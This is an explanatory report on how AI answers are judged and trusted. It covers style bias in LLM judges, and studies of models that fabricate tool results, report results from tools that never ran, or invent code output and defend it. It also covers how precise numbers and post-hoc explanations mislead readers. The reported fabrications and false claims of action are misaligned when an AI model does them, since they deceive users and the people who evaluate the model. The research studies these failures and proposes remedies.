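Crucible grades answers with programs and uses no LLM judges. The programs check, for instance, whether a calculated reaction energy is within 1 kilocalorie per mole of the reference value. Fluent writing can't influence these checks, but they can reject good work. A synthesis counts as correct only if one of the model's ten proposed routes matches the route in a patent, so a different route that would work scores zero.

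LLM judges remain common elsewhere, and they still respond to style. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers with the same content, one with headings and lists and one in plain prose. An unbiased judge would call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted answer minus the share in which it preferred the plain one. The table also gives a similar score for preferring longer answers.

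| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| **GPT-4o** | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of those pairs. Older judges often favoured whichever answer came first, but this bias had almost disappeared in the newer ones.

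These pairs contained no errors to find, so they don't directly test whether a judge prefers a wrong answer. But a judge that misses an error is in a similar position, because both answers look equally correct to it and style can decide the matter. Suppose that a wrong answer has the better style, and that the judge notices the error in a share $d$ of such pairs and always rejects the answer when it does. In the other pairs, it chooses the better style with probability $s$. It then chooses the correct answer with probability

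$$d + (1-d)(1-s),$$

which exceeds one half only if $d > (s-0.5)/s$. If Gemini 2.5 Pro never declared a tie, its bias score of 0.76 would mean that $s = 0.88$, and it would have to notice the error in at least 43% of pairs to prefer the correct answer more often than not. For GPT-4o, $s$ would be 0.55 and the threshold only 9%. Whether a judge prefers fluent errors therefore depends on both its taste in style and its knowledge of the subject.

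Studies in other fields also give reasons for caution about using language models as judges. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and Rohban (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured answers labelled "expert" over those labelled "human", and new answers over old ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that a language model's grades on a Polish legal exam differed substantially from those of human examiners. One examiner said an answer by Claude Sonnet 4 "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

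Better instructions help somewhat. Soumik had judges score accuracy and four other criteria, reason step by step and compare each pair of answers in both orders. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points, which supports the idea that EvaluatorGPT's rubric contributed to its mistakes. But no judge exceeded 71% agreement, and the human preferences were not a test of factual accuracy. In none of these studies did a recent judge grade ChemCrow's answers against GPT-4's, so it is unknown whether one would recognise the six-step route as wrong.

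## Invented tool results

Most of ChemToolAgent's errors on specialised chemistry tasks began with a wrong result from a tool. When a tool returns nothing usable or never runs, the model may still answer as if it had a result.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what models do when a tool fails. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems in 16 areas, such as banking, stock control, flights and medical results. Each answer was an exact value that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The accounts and patients did not exist, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

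The software forced the model to call the tool on its first turn and let it try again on the next two. Every call returned the same unusable result, so the only correct answer was to report that it had not obtained the value.

### Four kinds of response

Suppose the tool reports success but returns `#Zx!!` where the balance should be. Sethi and colleagues give each response one of four labels.

| Label | What the model tells the user |
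|---|---|
| **Honest report** | The account service returned an unreadable value, so the model cannot give the balance. |
| **Unfaithful refusal** | The model is not able to access account balances. |
| **Hedged response** | The balance appears to be `#Zx!!`, but this may be corrupted. |
| **Fabrication** | The balance is $4,182.30, or the balance is `#Zx!!`. |

The refusal is unfaithful because the tool is meant to look up balances and failed for another reason. Sethi and colleagues call both fabrications and unfaithful refusals dishonest. The word describes the response's content and does not imply intent.

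Someone who reads that their balance is `#Zx!!` will see that something has gone wrong, but $4,182.30 looks like a real balance. The first value also came from the tool. The published rates combine these two kinds of fabrication, so they don't show how often a model invented a believable number.

Labelling a refusal correctly requires knowing what the tool can do. In 336 of the questions, the user asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so a model that declined for that reason was telling the truth. The LLM judge still labelled some of these refusals unfaithful, and a person who checked ten of those labels found all ten wrong. Sethi and colleagues therefore based their main results on the other 688 questions.

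### Failures that look like successes

The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model from 2025. Its prompt resembled one a company might write for a customer assistant and included an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned. With this prompt, 97 of 688 responses (14.10%) were dishonest, and 96 of those were fabrications.

The rate depended mainly on whether the tool reported its failure. The table shows the results for each type of failure, with 86 questions per type.

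| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error | 0% |
| Timeout | Error | 0% |
| `[REDACTED]` in place of the value | Success | 45.3% |
| Unreadable text in place of the value | Success | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | Success | 18.6% |
| Data without the field the question needed | Success | 14.0% |
| No data | Success | 8.1% |
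| A response cut off before the value | Success | 3.5% |

Gemini gave no dishonest responses in 172 attempts when the tool reported an error, but 18.8% of its responses were dishonest when the tool reported success without supplying a usable value.

The overall rate of 14.10% therefore reflects the benchmark's equal mix of failures. A company whose tools mostly time out would see a rate near zero, while a company whose database hides restricted fields could see a much higher rate.

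The two highest fabrication rates came from tool results that had something else in place of the value. A model that copies whatever is there will tell the user that the balance is `[REDACTED]`, which counts as a fabrication. Many fabrications in these two groups may be of this kind, which a user would notice.

Sethi and colleagues suggest turning hidden tool failures into explicit errors before they reach the model, but they have not tested this. Software can easily replace an empty result with an error message. Outdated values are harder to catch because the software needs a limit on how old a balance or sensor reading can be and still be useful. The same precaution would suit a statistical predictor. Without it, if PitchCraft's pricing model returned a success message but no price, the agent writing the proposal would have to detect the missing price.

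### How the prompt changes the rate

Without the instruction to rely on the tool's value, 10.17% of Gemini's responses were dishonest. With a stronger version of the instruction, the rate was 12.06%, lower than under the ordinary deployment prompt. These figures are imprecise because the rate varied across the 16 areas. The 95% confidence interval for the deployment prompt runs from about 8% to 21%.

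Sethi and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. For these models, they report the change in fabrication between prompts but not the rates themselves. Adding the instruction to rely on the tool raised fabrication by 17.5 percentage points for Flash-Lite, 6.2 for gpt-oss-120b and 15.3 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 5.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An instruction to check the result lowered fabrication in all three additional models, though the drop in one of them could have been due to chance.

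It makes sense that such an instruction would increase fabrication, because it assumes the tool has returned a value. Developers may not notice this assumption, since the instruction is good advice whenever the tool works.

Many developers start with a ready-made prompt from an agent framework, a software package for building tool-using systems. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine frameworks and found that none covered what the model should do when a tool fails. They tested three with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The dishonest rate was 12.06% with smolagents, 13.41% with LlamaIndex and 24.67% with CrewAI, whose prompt most firmly requires a final answer. The LlamaIndex and CrewAI figures come from a simpler test in which the model wrote a single reply to a completed call, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

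### Giving the model a way to report failure

The most effective remedy was a short addition to the prompt that required the model to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. The prompt told it to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value, and listed examples such as an error, an empty result, a redacted placeholder and unreadable text.

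With this addition, dishonest responses fell from 97 to 6, or from 14.10% to 0.87%. The change improved 92 responses and made one worse.

Sethi and colleagues compared the status line with two instructions to check the tool's result. Replacing the instruction to rely on the tool with one to verify its output reduced the dishonest rate to 4.51%. Keeping the original instruction and adding one to verify the output reduced it to 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues argue that these results differed from the status line's because neither version gave the model an alternative if the check failed. A model that is told to give a balance but finds none has to break an instruction or make something up. The status line gives it an approved way to report the failure.

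The position of the line probably helps too, because an invented balance is an unlikely continuation of "FAILED".

The successful instruction also listed most of the failures used in the benchmark, so the model may have benefited from knowing what to look for. The experiment does not separate the effect of this list from that of the status line. Testing each alone would show how much it contributes.

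The remedy was less effective with the frameworks' own prompts. It lowered the dishonest rate from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex, but only by about half with smolagents, from 12.06% to 5.81%. With CrewAI, the rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on the eight areas that Sethi and colleagues had not used to choose the remedy.

Software can also read the status line and stop a doubtful answer before it reaches the user. The judge labelled at least 99.69% of the responses marked FAILED as honest reports. When the model left out the line despite the instruction, 46% to 49% of its responses were fabrications, so a missing line is also a warning. The line does not guarantee that the rest of the response is true, because some responses correctly began with FAILED but then gave a false reason for the failure.

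It is also unclear how often the added instruction would make a model reject a good result and so miss a correct answer. Every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have got a perfect score. Sethi and colleagues report no matching test with usable results.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from the same family as the main model, assigned the labels, and one person reviewed only 30 responses. On questions within the tool's purpose, the person's labels matched Gemini's 94.4% of the time, which in a sample this small must mean 17 cases out of 18. Gemini found all ten fabrications in the sample, but a model that missed one in five would still find all ten about 11% of the time. Gemini may also have been more likely to label a response honest if the response started with FAILED. Labeling errors could change the exact rates, but they are unlikely to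 explain most of the drop from 97 to 6.

### Answers written before the tool runs

In that benchmark, the tool always ran, but *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found that models often reported results from tools that had never run. Gurram gave 13 models, most from 2024 or earlier, simulated tools for tasks such as checking the weather, managing a calendar and looking up a patient's record.

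The runs came from an experiment on a different problem. The software changed one argument in the model's first call, for example from London to Manchester, to see whether the model would notice the wrong result. Gurram then counted the runs in which the final answer claimed a result even though no tool had returned anything. The table gives these as a share of all the runs with a planned change, whether or not the final answer was wrong.

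| Model | Runs | No tool call | Invented a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B** | 200 | 63.0% | 42.5% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 200 | 95.0% | 38.5% |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 200 | 40.5% | 18.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 50 | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 200 | 39.0% | 17.0% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 200 | 60.0% | 14.5% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 200 | 15.0% | 11.0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 200 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
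| **o3-mini** | 50 | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | 200 | 30.0% | 6.5% |
| **GPT-4.1-nano** | 200 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| **GPT-4o** | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 200 | 0.5% | 0% |

The true rates are probably higher, because the fixed rule Gurram used to identify invented results missed about a third of the cases that an LLM judge flagged. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate was 65.5% according to the judge's labels. No human has yet checked either set of labels.

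Most of these invented results came from the way Gurram's software handled tool calls. It did not pause the model after a call to run the tool, so a model asked about the weather in Mumbai could write a call to the weather tool and then immediately write a final answer of "31°C and humid". The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run without executing the call.

In 469 runs of the nine proprietary models, no tool call ran. In 462 of those runs, the model wrote the call and the final answer together, and its "result" was only a likely continuation of the text.

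The rates therefore apply to a model running in particular software. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in this software, but in 93.5% with native function calling, an interface that treats calls separately from ordinary text. Gurram expects that native function calling would prevent many of the invented results, as would stopping the model after each call or rejecting a final answer that follows a call the software hasn't run.

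The choice of model still matters. GPT-4o ran a tool in all 50 of its attempts with the same software. When no tool ran, GPT-4.1-mini invented a result in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 29 of 120, according to the LLM judge.

Simulated tools do not seem to explain the problem. In a smaller test, Gurram gave four OpenAI models the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones, including web search and Python. The models gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of the runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of the runs with real ones.

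### How invented results distort test scores

An evaluation that checks only the final answer can reward a model for inventing tool results. In runs where Gurram left the calls unchanged, Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 94% of the tasks he could check. Still, 63.4% of its answers counted as correct in a simple comparison with the benchmark's reference texts. When Gurram also checked the calls and results in the trace, only 5.6% counted as correct.

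The simple comparison failed because the reference texts described the tasks without giving the answers. An answer about Mumbai could match "Weather analysis for Mumbai" whatever temperature it gave. Human graders had trouble for the same reason. Three people graded 100 runs using these descriptions, and in eight cases a majority accepted a plausible answer even though no tool had run.

A model that skips its tools can also look unusually resistant to bad data. Gurram compared each run in which he had planned to change the tool call with an unchanged run of the same task. When the changed call ran without errors, 71.0% of answers were wrong, compared with 26.3% in the unchanged runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash's share of wrong answers rose only from 94.9% to 95.4%, because it rarely made a call that the software could change.

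The models that did run the changed call faced another hidden failure, because a call for Manchester's weather returns the same success message as one for London's. They seldom recovered, and in more than half of the answers that the change turned from right to wrong, the model never repeated the call with the correct argument.

### Invented output in real conversations

Both experiments used artificial tasks, but O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, found similar behaviour in people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The assistant had no tools, which users did not always realise.

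The team searched 11,429 conversations containing Python code and read 754 that looked relevant. In 450, the user seemed to expect something the assistant could not do. In 84 of these, the user asked it to run code or give the code's output. In one case, the model answered, "Sure! Here's the result of running the above code", and supplied plausible output. In another, it claimed to have tested a program on a website.

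Some of the invented output was wrong. One user gave the model eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The model wrote a Python script, then an "Output" block listing two combinations. Both added up to 389, but they included 6 and 14, which were not in the user's list.

Invented output can also be correct. Many users asked about short teaching programs, and a language model can often predict the output of such programs without running them. A user who finds such output correct may then trust the model's claim to have run a longer program, whose output it is more likely to predict incorrectly.

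A model could also answer honestly at first, then invent an answer when the user persisted. One person asked to see the contents of a log file, giving a placeholder path from the model's own example. The model first explained that the file did not exist. After repeated requests, it wrote an example log, a script to read it and the script's output.

O'Brien and colleagues counted explicit refusals but not fabrications. The model refused at some point in 35.7% of the conversations about running code and 25.3% of those about opening web pages. It was not always dishonest in the other conversations, since it sometimes offered a script for the user to run or added a warning.

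Refusals were much more common (62.9%) when users asked for pictures, sound or other output that the assistant could not display. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that in text it is easy to imitate having read a web page but hard to imitate an image. Judging by their internet addresses, none of the 62 people who asked for such output did so again in another conversation. Of the 144 who expected web access, 26 did so more than once. Some users may have kept asking because an invented answer hid the limitation. Or those who got a refusal may have stopped using the assistant.

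Newer models have shown similar behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues quote a report by the research lab Transluce on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI released in 2025. The report found that o3 "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" and defends these claims at length when users challenge them. Asking a model whether it ran the code is therefore unreliable, but a trace would show whether a tool ran.

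### When the tool and the model's memory disagree

A model can also receive a usable result and fail to use it because it conflicts with what the model learned in training. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) measured how often such conflicts arise by asking seven models the same questions twice, once with instructions to use only memory and once with instructions to use only tools. Most of the questions came from mathematics, science and general-knowledge exams.

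The table shows how often the two answers differed and which was right, as a percentage of all questions.

| Model | Answers differed | Only the tool answer was right | Only the memory answer was right | Both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 14.1 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 15.3 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 15.5 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| **Qwen2.5 72B** | 26.9 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
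| **QwQ 32B** | 75.4 | 5.6 | 33.4 | 36.4 |
| **Groq Llama 3 8B** | 83.2 | 1.2 | 38.1 | 44.0 |
| **Watt 8B** | 48.6 | 4.8 | 18.9 | 24.9 |

The paper reports an average conflict rate of 49.8%, but the seven rates in its own table average 39.9%. Neither average shows how much the models differed. When only one of the two answers was right, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 had the right answer from the tool about two to three times as often as from memory. For the other four models, memory was right more often.

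The "tool answer" is what the model wrote when it had to use tools, so it can be wrong even if the tool was accurate. The model may have chosen the wrong tool, filled in its inputs incorrectly or misread its output. A calculator alone would not make 33% of mathematical answers wrong. QwQ and the two smallest models probably used their tools badly.

Cheng and colleagues then gave each model both of its answers and asked it to resolve the conflict. They define memory bias as the chance that the model keeps a wrong answer from memory when the tool answer is right, and tool bias as the chance that it follows a wrong tool answer when memory is right. GPT-4o had a memory bias of 41.9% and a tool bias of 41.7%. For DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, both biases were between 36% and 44%. The other three models had almost no tool bias, but their memory bias ranged from 16% to 51%.

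On these definitions, GPT-4o was only slightly better than a coin toss at choosing between a right answer and a wrong one. It would have done better by always trusting the tool. Both of its answers were right on 74.2% of the questions, so following the tool every time would give 74.2 + 7.2 = 81.4% correct. Its own choices would give

$$74.2 + 7.2 \times (1 - 0.419) + 2.7 \times (1 - 0.417) \approx 80.0\%.$$

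This calculation is uncertain because the paper later describes tool bias differently, as the share of all outputs that rely too heavily on a tool.

Cheng and colleagues tried three ways to reduce conflicts. A prompt warning the model about possible misinformation lowered the conflict rate by 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points. Presenting the model's answers as someone's opinion lowered the rate for some models but slightly raised it for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Retrieving additional documents worked best, lowering the rate from 14.1% to 11.5% for GPT-4o and from 75.4% to 55.7% for QwQ.

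None of the remedies removed most of the conflicts, and it is unclear whether they made the answers more factual. Cheng and colleagues measured how often the two answers differed after each remedy, but not how often the answers were right, so a remedy that led the model to the same wrong answer both times would count as an improvement.

These results also don't show what a model should do with a statistical predictor's output. The exam questions have exact answers, so if the model's answer and the tool's result differ, at least one must be wrong. But if a model recalls that kitchens usually cost about 20,000 and a predictor returns 16,000 for a particular job, both figures are estimates, and the final bill may match neither. Choosing between them requires knowing how accurate the predictor has been on similar jobs.

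## Why a number in fluent prose is believed

To know how far to trust an estimate, a reader needs the predictor's record on similar cases. The developers usually have that record, but most of it doesn't reach the reader. The answer may also include details that the predictor never supplied.

### One price, from predictor to proposal

PitchCraft, for example, writes sales proposals around a predicted price. Suppose its predictor returns 16,187.43 for a new project. The errors in Chen and Bibi's test imply a rough 90% interval from $8,400 to $24,000, but the tool result contains only the number, so the agent that writes the proposal never receives the interval.

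The prose also leaves out which deals the estimate is based on and when they were made. The predictor learned mainly from one agency's deals, so it roughly estimates what this agency would have charged at the time. The real deals cover 22 industries, with fewer than two deals per industry on average, and Chen and Bibi left industry out of the inputs because they had so few records. A client in an industry the agency has never served gets a price in the same form as any other client.

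The digits remain, however, and the predictor can output many decimal places no matter how large its error is. When its average error is thousands of dollars, even the second digit of 16,187.43 is uncertain.

Finally, the agent has to justify the price in the proposal. It fills in a form whose pricing section has five required fields: the total price, the currency, the deposit, the final payment and `value_justification`, a text that explains the price. There is no field for a range or for the predictor's error. The agent could mention doubts in the justification, but that field is meant to defend the price. An earlier form in Chen and Bibi's system records a confidence level and a source for the client's revenue, so the system tracks uncertainty about one input but not about the price.

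The wording in this table is invented, but it follows those steps.

| Stage | What it contains | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| What the developers know | About $16,000, probably between $8,400 and $24,000, judging by this agency's past deals | |
| Tool result | 16187.43 | The range, population and date are gone. |
| First draft | "The price for this project is $16,187.43." | The estimate has become an assertion. |
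| Proposal | "The price of $16,187.43 reflects your $5 million revenue and the urgency of the problem." | The model has added a reason. |

The client can accept this price as stated because it is an offer. The agency employee who approves the proposal is more likely to be misled. Chen and Bibi report that this review takes under ten minutes, which leaves little time to question a finished document.

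### How an attribution differs from a plausible story

A feature attribution calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction. The simplest kind changes one input and runs the predictor again. For the typical project in Chen and Bibi's tests, the predicted price was about $8,100 with a pain severity score of 3 and $10,800 with a score of 4. The extra point therefore added $2,700, and anyone with the predictor can repeat the calculation.

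Attribution is harder when inputs interact. Raising the integration score from 3 to 4 on its own gives $11,200, an increase of $3,100. Suppose that raising both scores gives $15,000, an invented figure. The total increase is then $6,900, which is $1,100 more than the two separate increases combined. A common solution, the Shapley value, averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could change. For pain severity, this gives

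$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(10{,}800 - 8{,}100) + (15{,}000 - 11{,}200)\big] = 3{,}250.$$

The same calculation gives $3,650 for integration, and the two shares add up to $6,900.

A language model fills in `value_justification` by writing a sentence that connects the price to facts about the client, without calculating whether those facts justify the price. It could write an equally fluent sentence if the price were half as high.

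Chen and Bibi's example of an agent that raises a predicted $16,200 to $18,000 shows the difference. The agent explains the original prediction by an integration score of 4 and an eight-week timeline. But in their tests, a project with those two values came to only about $11,200 when the other inputs were typical. If the example uses the same predictor, the other $5,000 or so came from inputs the agent doesn't mention.

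Chen and Bibi recommend that prediction tools return feature importances. These usually describe a predictor's behaviour over many cases, so they would not show what raised a particular price. Even a correct attribution for that price would explain only how the predictor reached its number, which could still be wrong.

### Precise numbers as a sign of confidence

When people state a number, its precision is a reasonable clue to how much they know. Someone who says that a wall is 4.32 metres long has probably measured it. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that when people made estimates under uncertainty, those with more significant figures tended to be more accurate. Precision also gave information about accuracy that people's stated confidence did not. This connection doesn't hold for a language model that only predicts text, because it can return as many digits for a wild guess as for a good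 estimate.

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) tested whether people use precision to choose advisers. The second of their two studies was a game like the television show *The Price Is Right*, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*. Participants saw suggestions from audience members, estimated price ranges for three objects, then chose some of those audience members to help with later estimates. They were more likely to choose people who had given more precise figures. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* gives the example of $63 instead of $60.

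The study measured which advisers participants wanted, which is not quite the same as how firmly they believed a number. It also presented the advisers as people, so the result may not apply to software.

Apparent confidence can also count against an adviser. Sah (2013) found that accurate advisers benefit from showing confidence, but the results supported the view that overconfidence backfires once others discover the errors. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who score well on a test of reflective thinking tend to see high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seems to allow certainty.

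### Numbers outweigh words

A number can also draw attention away from what the answer describes in words. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments on this, with over 23,000 participants. In one, 1,000 people chose between an expensive, highly rated hotel and a cheaper, lower-rated one. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars.

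When the ratings were numbers, 51.6% of people chose the better, more expensive hotel, compared with 33.0% when the prices were numbers. The effect size was $h = 0.38$, on a standard measure of the difference between two proportions where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium. The effect was larger in a similar choice between restaurants ($h = 0.60$).

Chang and colleagues think the effect occurs because numbers are easier to compare. In support of this, the effect shrank when the numbers were harder to process, and it was stronger in people who felt comfortable with numbers. Actual skill with numbers made no such difference. The researchers also used the restaurants to test whether people take a number as a sign that the attribute matters, by asking which attribute was more important. About the same share named cost whether they saw it as a number (72.4%) or as symbols (76.4%), which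 counts against that explanation.

In these experiments, people chose between options, and no chatbot wrote the descriptions. If the effect carries over to chatbot answers, many readers of "$16,187.43, although our data for this industry is limited" would remember the price and mostly forget the caveat. Chicago Booth Review's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* gives the example of a patient with terminal cancer weighing life expectancy, which is easy to quantify, against quality of life, which is harder. The researchers advise anyone presenting such a choice to stress the size of whatever they can't express as a number.

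### Explanations and false trust

In PitchCraft's justification field, the model defends a price it has already chosen. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested how similar explanations affect people who can't check an answer themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati assigned 25 high-school graduates to each of five conditions and showed each person eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants earned $0.25 each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

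Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw the model's full reasoning or a summary of it. In the other two conditions, a different model wrote an explanation afterwards. One-sided explanations gave only reasons to believe the answer, even when it was wrong, and two-sided explanations gave reasons for and against it.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of answers judged correct that are actually wrong. If $a$ is the share of the model's answers that are right, and readers accept a share $c$ of the right answers and $w$ of the wrong ones, then

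$$\text{false trust} = \frac{(1-a)\,w}{(1-a)\,w + a\,c}.$$

In this study $a$ was one half, so the formula reduces to $w/(w+c)$. The table gives all three rates as percentages.

| What participants saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 54.2 | 60.4 | 47.3 |
| **One-sided explanation** | 58.0 | 74.0 | 43.9 |
| **Summary of the reasoning** | 51.0 | 66.0 | 43.6 |
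| **Full reasoning** | 54.0 | 75.0 | 41.9 |
| **Two-sided explanation** | 46.9 | 67.7 | 40.9 |

In the paper's own figures, false trust was highest when people saw the answer with no explanation, although the paper claims that reasoning and one-sided explanations increased it. One-sided explanations raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 54.2% to 58.0%, but they raised acceptance of right answers by more, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of everything accepted. With two-sided explanations, people accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones than with the answer alone.

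Each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the differences between conditions on those answers are uncertain. Even if every judgement were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between one-sided and two-sided explanations about one time in eight. The false trust rates also depend on the model being wrong half the time. If it were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, false trust with one-sided explanations would be about 8%.

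Participants also rated whether the explanation helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They said it did for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the full reasoning, even though the one-sided explanations came from another model that had no part in the original answer. A reader of a PitchCraft proposal could likewise mistake the justification for an account of how the predictor set the price.

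### Advice without feedback

People might learn to distrust an assistant that is often wrong if they find out about its errors. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants still relied on the model. In the first experiment, 123 students (after exclusions) saw the correct answer after each conversation.

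With such feedback, participants followed a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive.

In the third experiment, conversations with the assistant were much more persuasive than a single line stating which answer it considered correct. This supports the idea that prose makes an answer more persuasive, although the model could also respond to objections in a conversation. In the fourth experiment, which included feedback, participants followed advice from language models more often than advice from humans (83% against 65%).

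Feedback on estimates is often slow or missing. A homeowner may wait months for the final bill, and PitchCraft has no way to feed the outcomes of its deals back into the pricing model. The experiments used questions with a right answer, so we can only infer that people calibrate their trust in estimates the same way.

Even an unexplained verdict can persuade people. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) had 300 people in the United States rate ten health claims before and after seeing an AI system's verdict, which was wrong half the time. When the verdict came without an explanation, more than half of the participants moved towards it. Adding a plausible or implausible explanation changed how often people accepted the verdict, but often had less effect than the verdict itself.

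### When the stated confidence is wrong

Adding a probability or range should help the reader, but only if it is accurate. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify the American city shown in a photograph. Participants chose a city, saw an AI system's suggestion with a confidence score, and then made a final choice. The suggestions were right 70% of the time in every group, but the average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

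| Average confidence shown | Misuse (following wrong advice) | Disuse (rejecting right advice) | Gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60% (too low)** | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| **70% (accurate)** | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| **80% (too high)** | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |

Accurate scores produced the largest gain. Most people could not tell when a score was too high or too low. Only 26% of those who saw inflated scores recognised that they were too high.

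In a second experiment, another 126 people first learned whether the system was overconfident, underconfident or accurate, and got feedback on ten practice photographs. This time, 74% of the group with inflated scores recognised the problem, and their misuse fell from 41.3% to 31.6%. But they also rejected more of the good advice, and their accuracy rose by only 8.0 points, not significantly more than the 7.2 points without the warning. A general warning that a predictor is overconfident is therefore a poor substitute for an accurate interval.

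### What these experiments leave untested

The experiments separately support the claims that people prefer precise advisers, give extra weight to numbers, find explanations written after a prediction helpful, and struggle to detect inaccurate confidence scores. It is an inference that these effects add up when a chatbot reports a statistical estimate.

None of these studies varied the number of digits in a chatbot's estimate, or compared a number labelled as a tool's output with the same number unlabelled. In Sergeeva and colleagues' study, every verdict began "Based on the data collected by the system", so we can't tell whether that phrase made a difference. A label might make a number seem more objective, or remind readers that it is only a model's output.

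Researchers could directly test whether precision misleads readers by showing them either "$16,187" or "about $16,000", with or without the words "our pricing model estimates", and then asking what range of final prices they expect. If precision does mislead them, those who saw $16,187 should expect a narrower range.

### The case for numbers

Numbers are still more useful than vague phrases. The kitchen in the earlier example had an estimated cost of 16,000, with a 90% interval from 13,000 to 19,000. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a homeowner with a budget of 18,000 has about a 14% chance of going over it. If the estimate said only "It should come in around your budget", one homeowner could expect almost no risk and another an even chance of going over. It would also be impossible to check that phrase against later bills.

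Advisers don't necessarily lose credibility by expressing uncertainty in numbers. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, which covers 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people preferred confident advisers to those who said they were "not sure", but they did not dislike advisers who gave ranges or numerical probabilities. In some of the studies, participants predicted baseball games with advice based on betting markets. They were more likely to prefer the second of two advisers when that adviser gave uncertain advice, such as a percentage, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

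It is less clear whether people follow such advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) describe earlier research as mixed on whether people are more or less likely to use an estimate when it comes with a confidence interval. If the predictor is poor, it may be better for people to use its estimate less.

### One estimate, written two ways

Suppose that PitchCraft's agent writes a note to the employee who will approve the price. A bad version would be:

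> The right price for this project is $16,187.43. This reflects the client's $5 million revenue and the urgency of their problem.

A better version would be:

> Our pricing model estimates about $16,000, with a rough 90% range of $8,000 to $24,000. I have not adjusted this estimate. In a test on 14 records, the model's average error was about $3,700. It was trained mainly on 40 of our own deals, the latest from March 2025, and none were in healthcare. The estimate assumes an integration difficulty of 4 out of 5, based on the sales call. With a score of 3, the model gives about $12,500.

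The test results come from Chen and Bibi, but the date, the missing industry and the $12,500 are invented. Rounding to the nearest thousand removes digits that carry no information. The caveat about healthcare is also stated as a count, which may make it harder to overlook than "limited data". The note replaces a story about the client with an attribution that the employee can check by listening to the call and rerunning the predictor.

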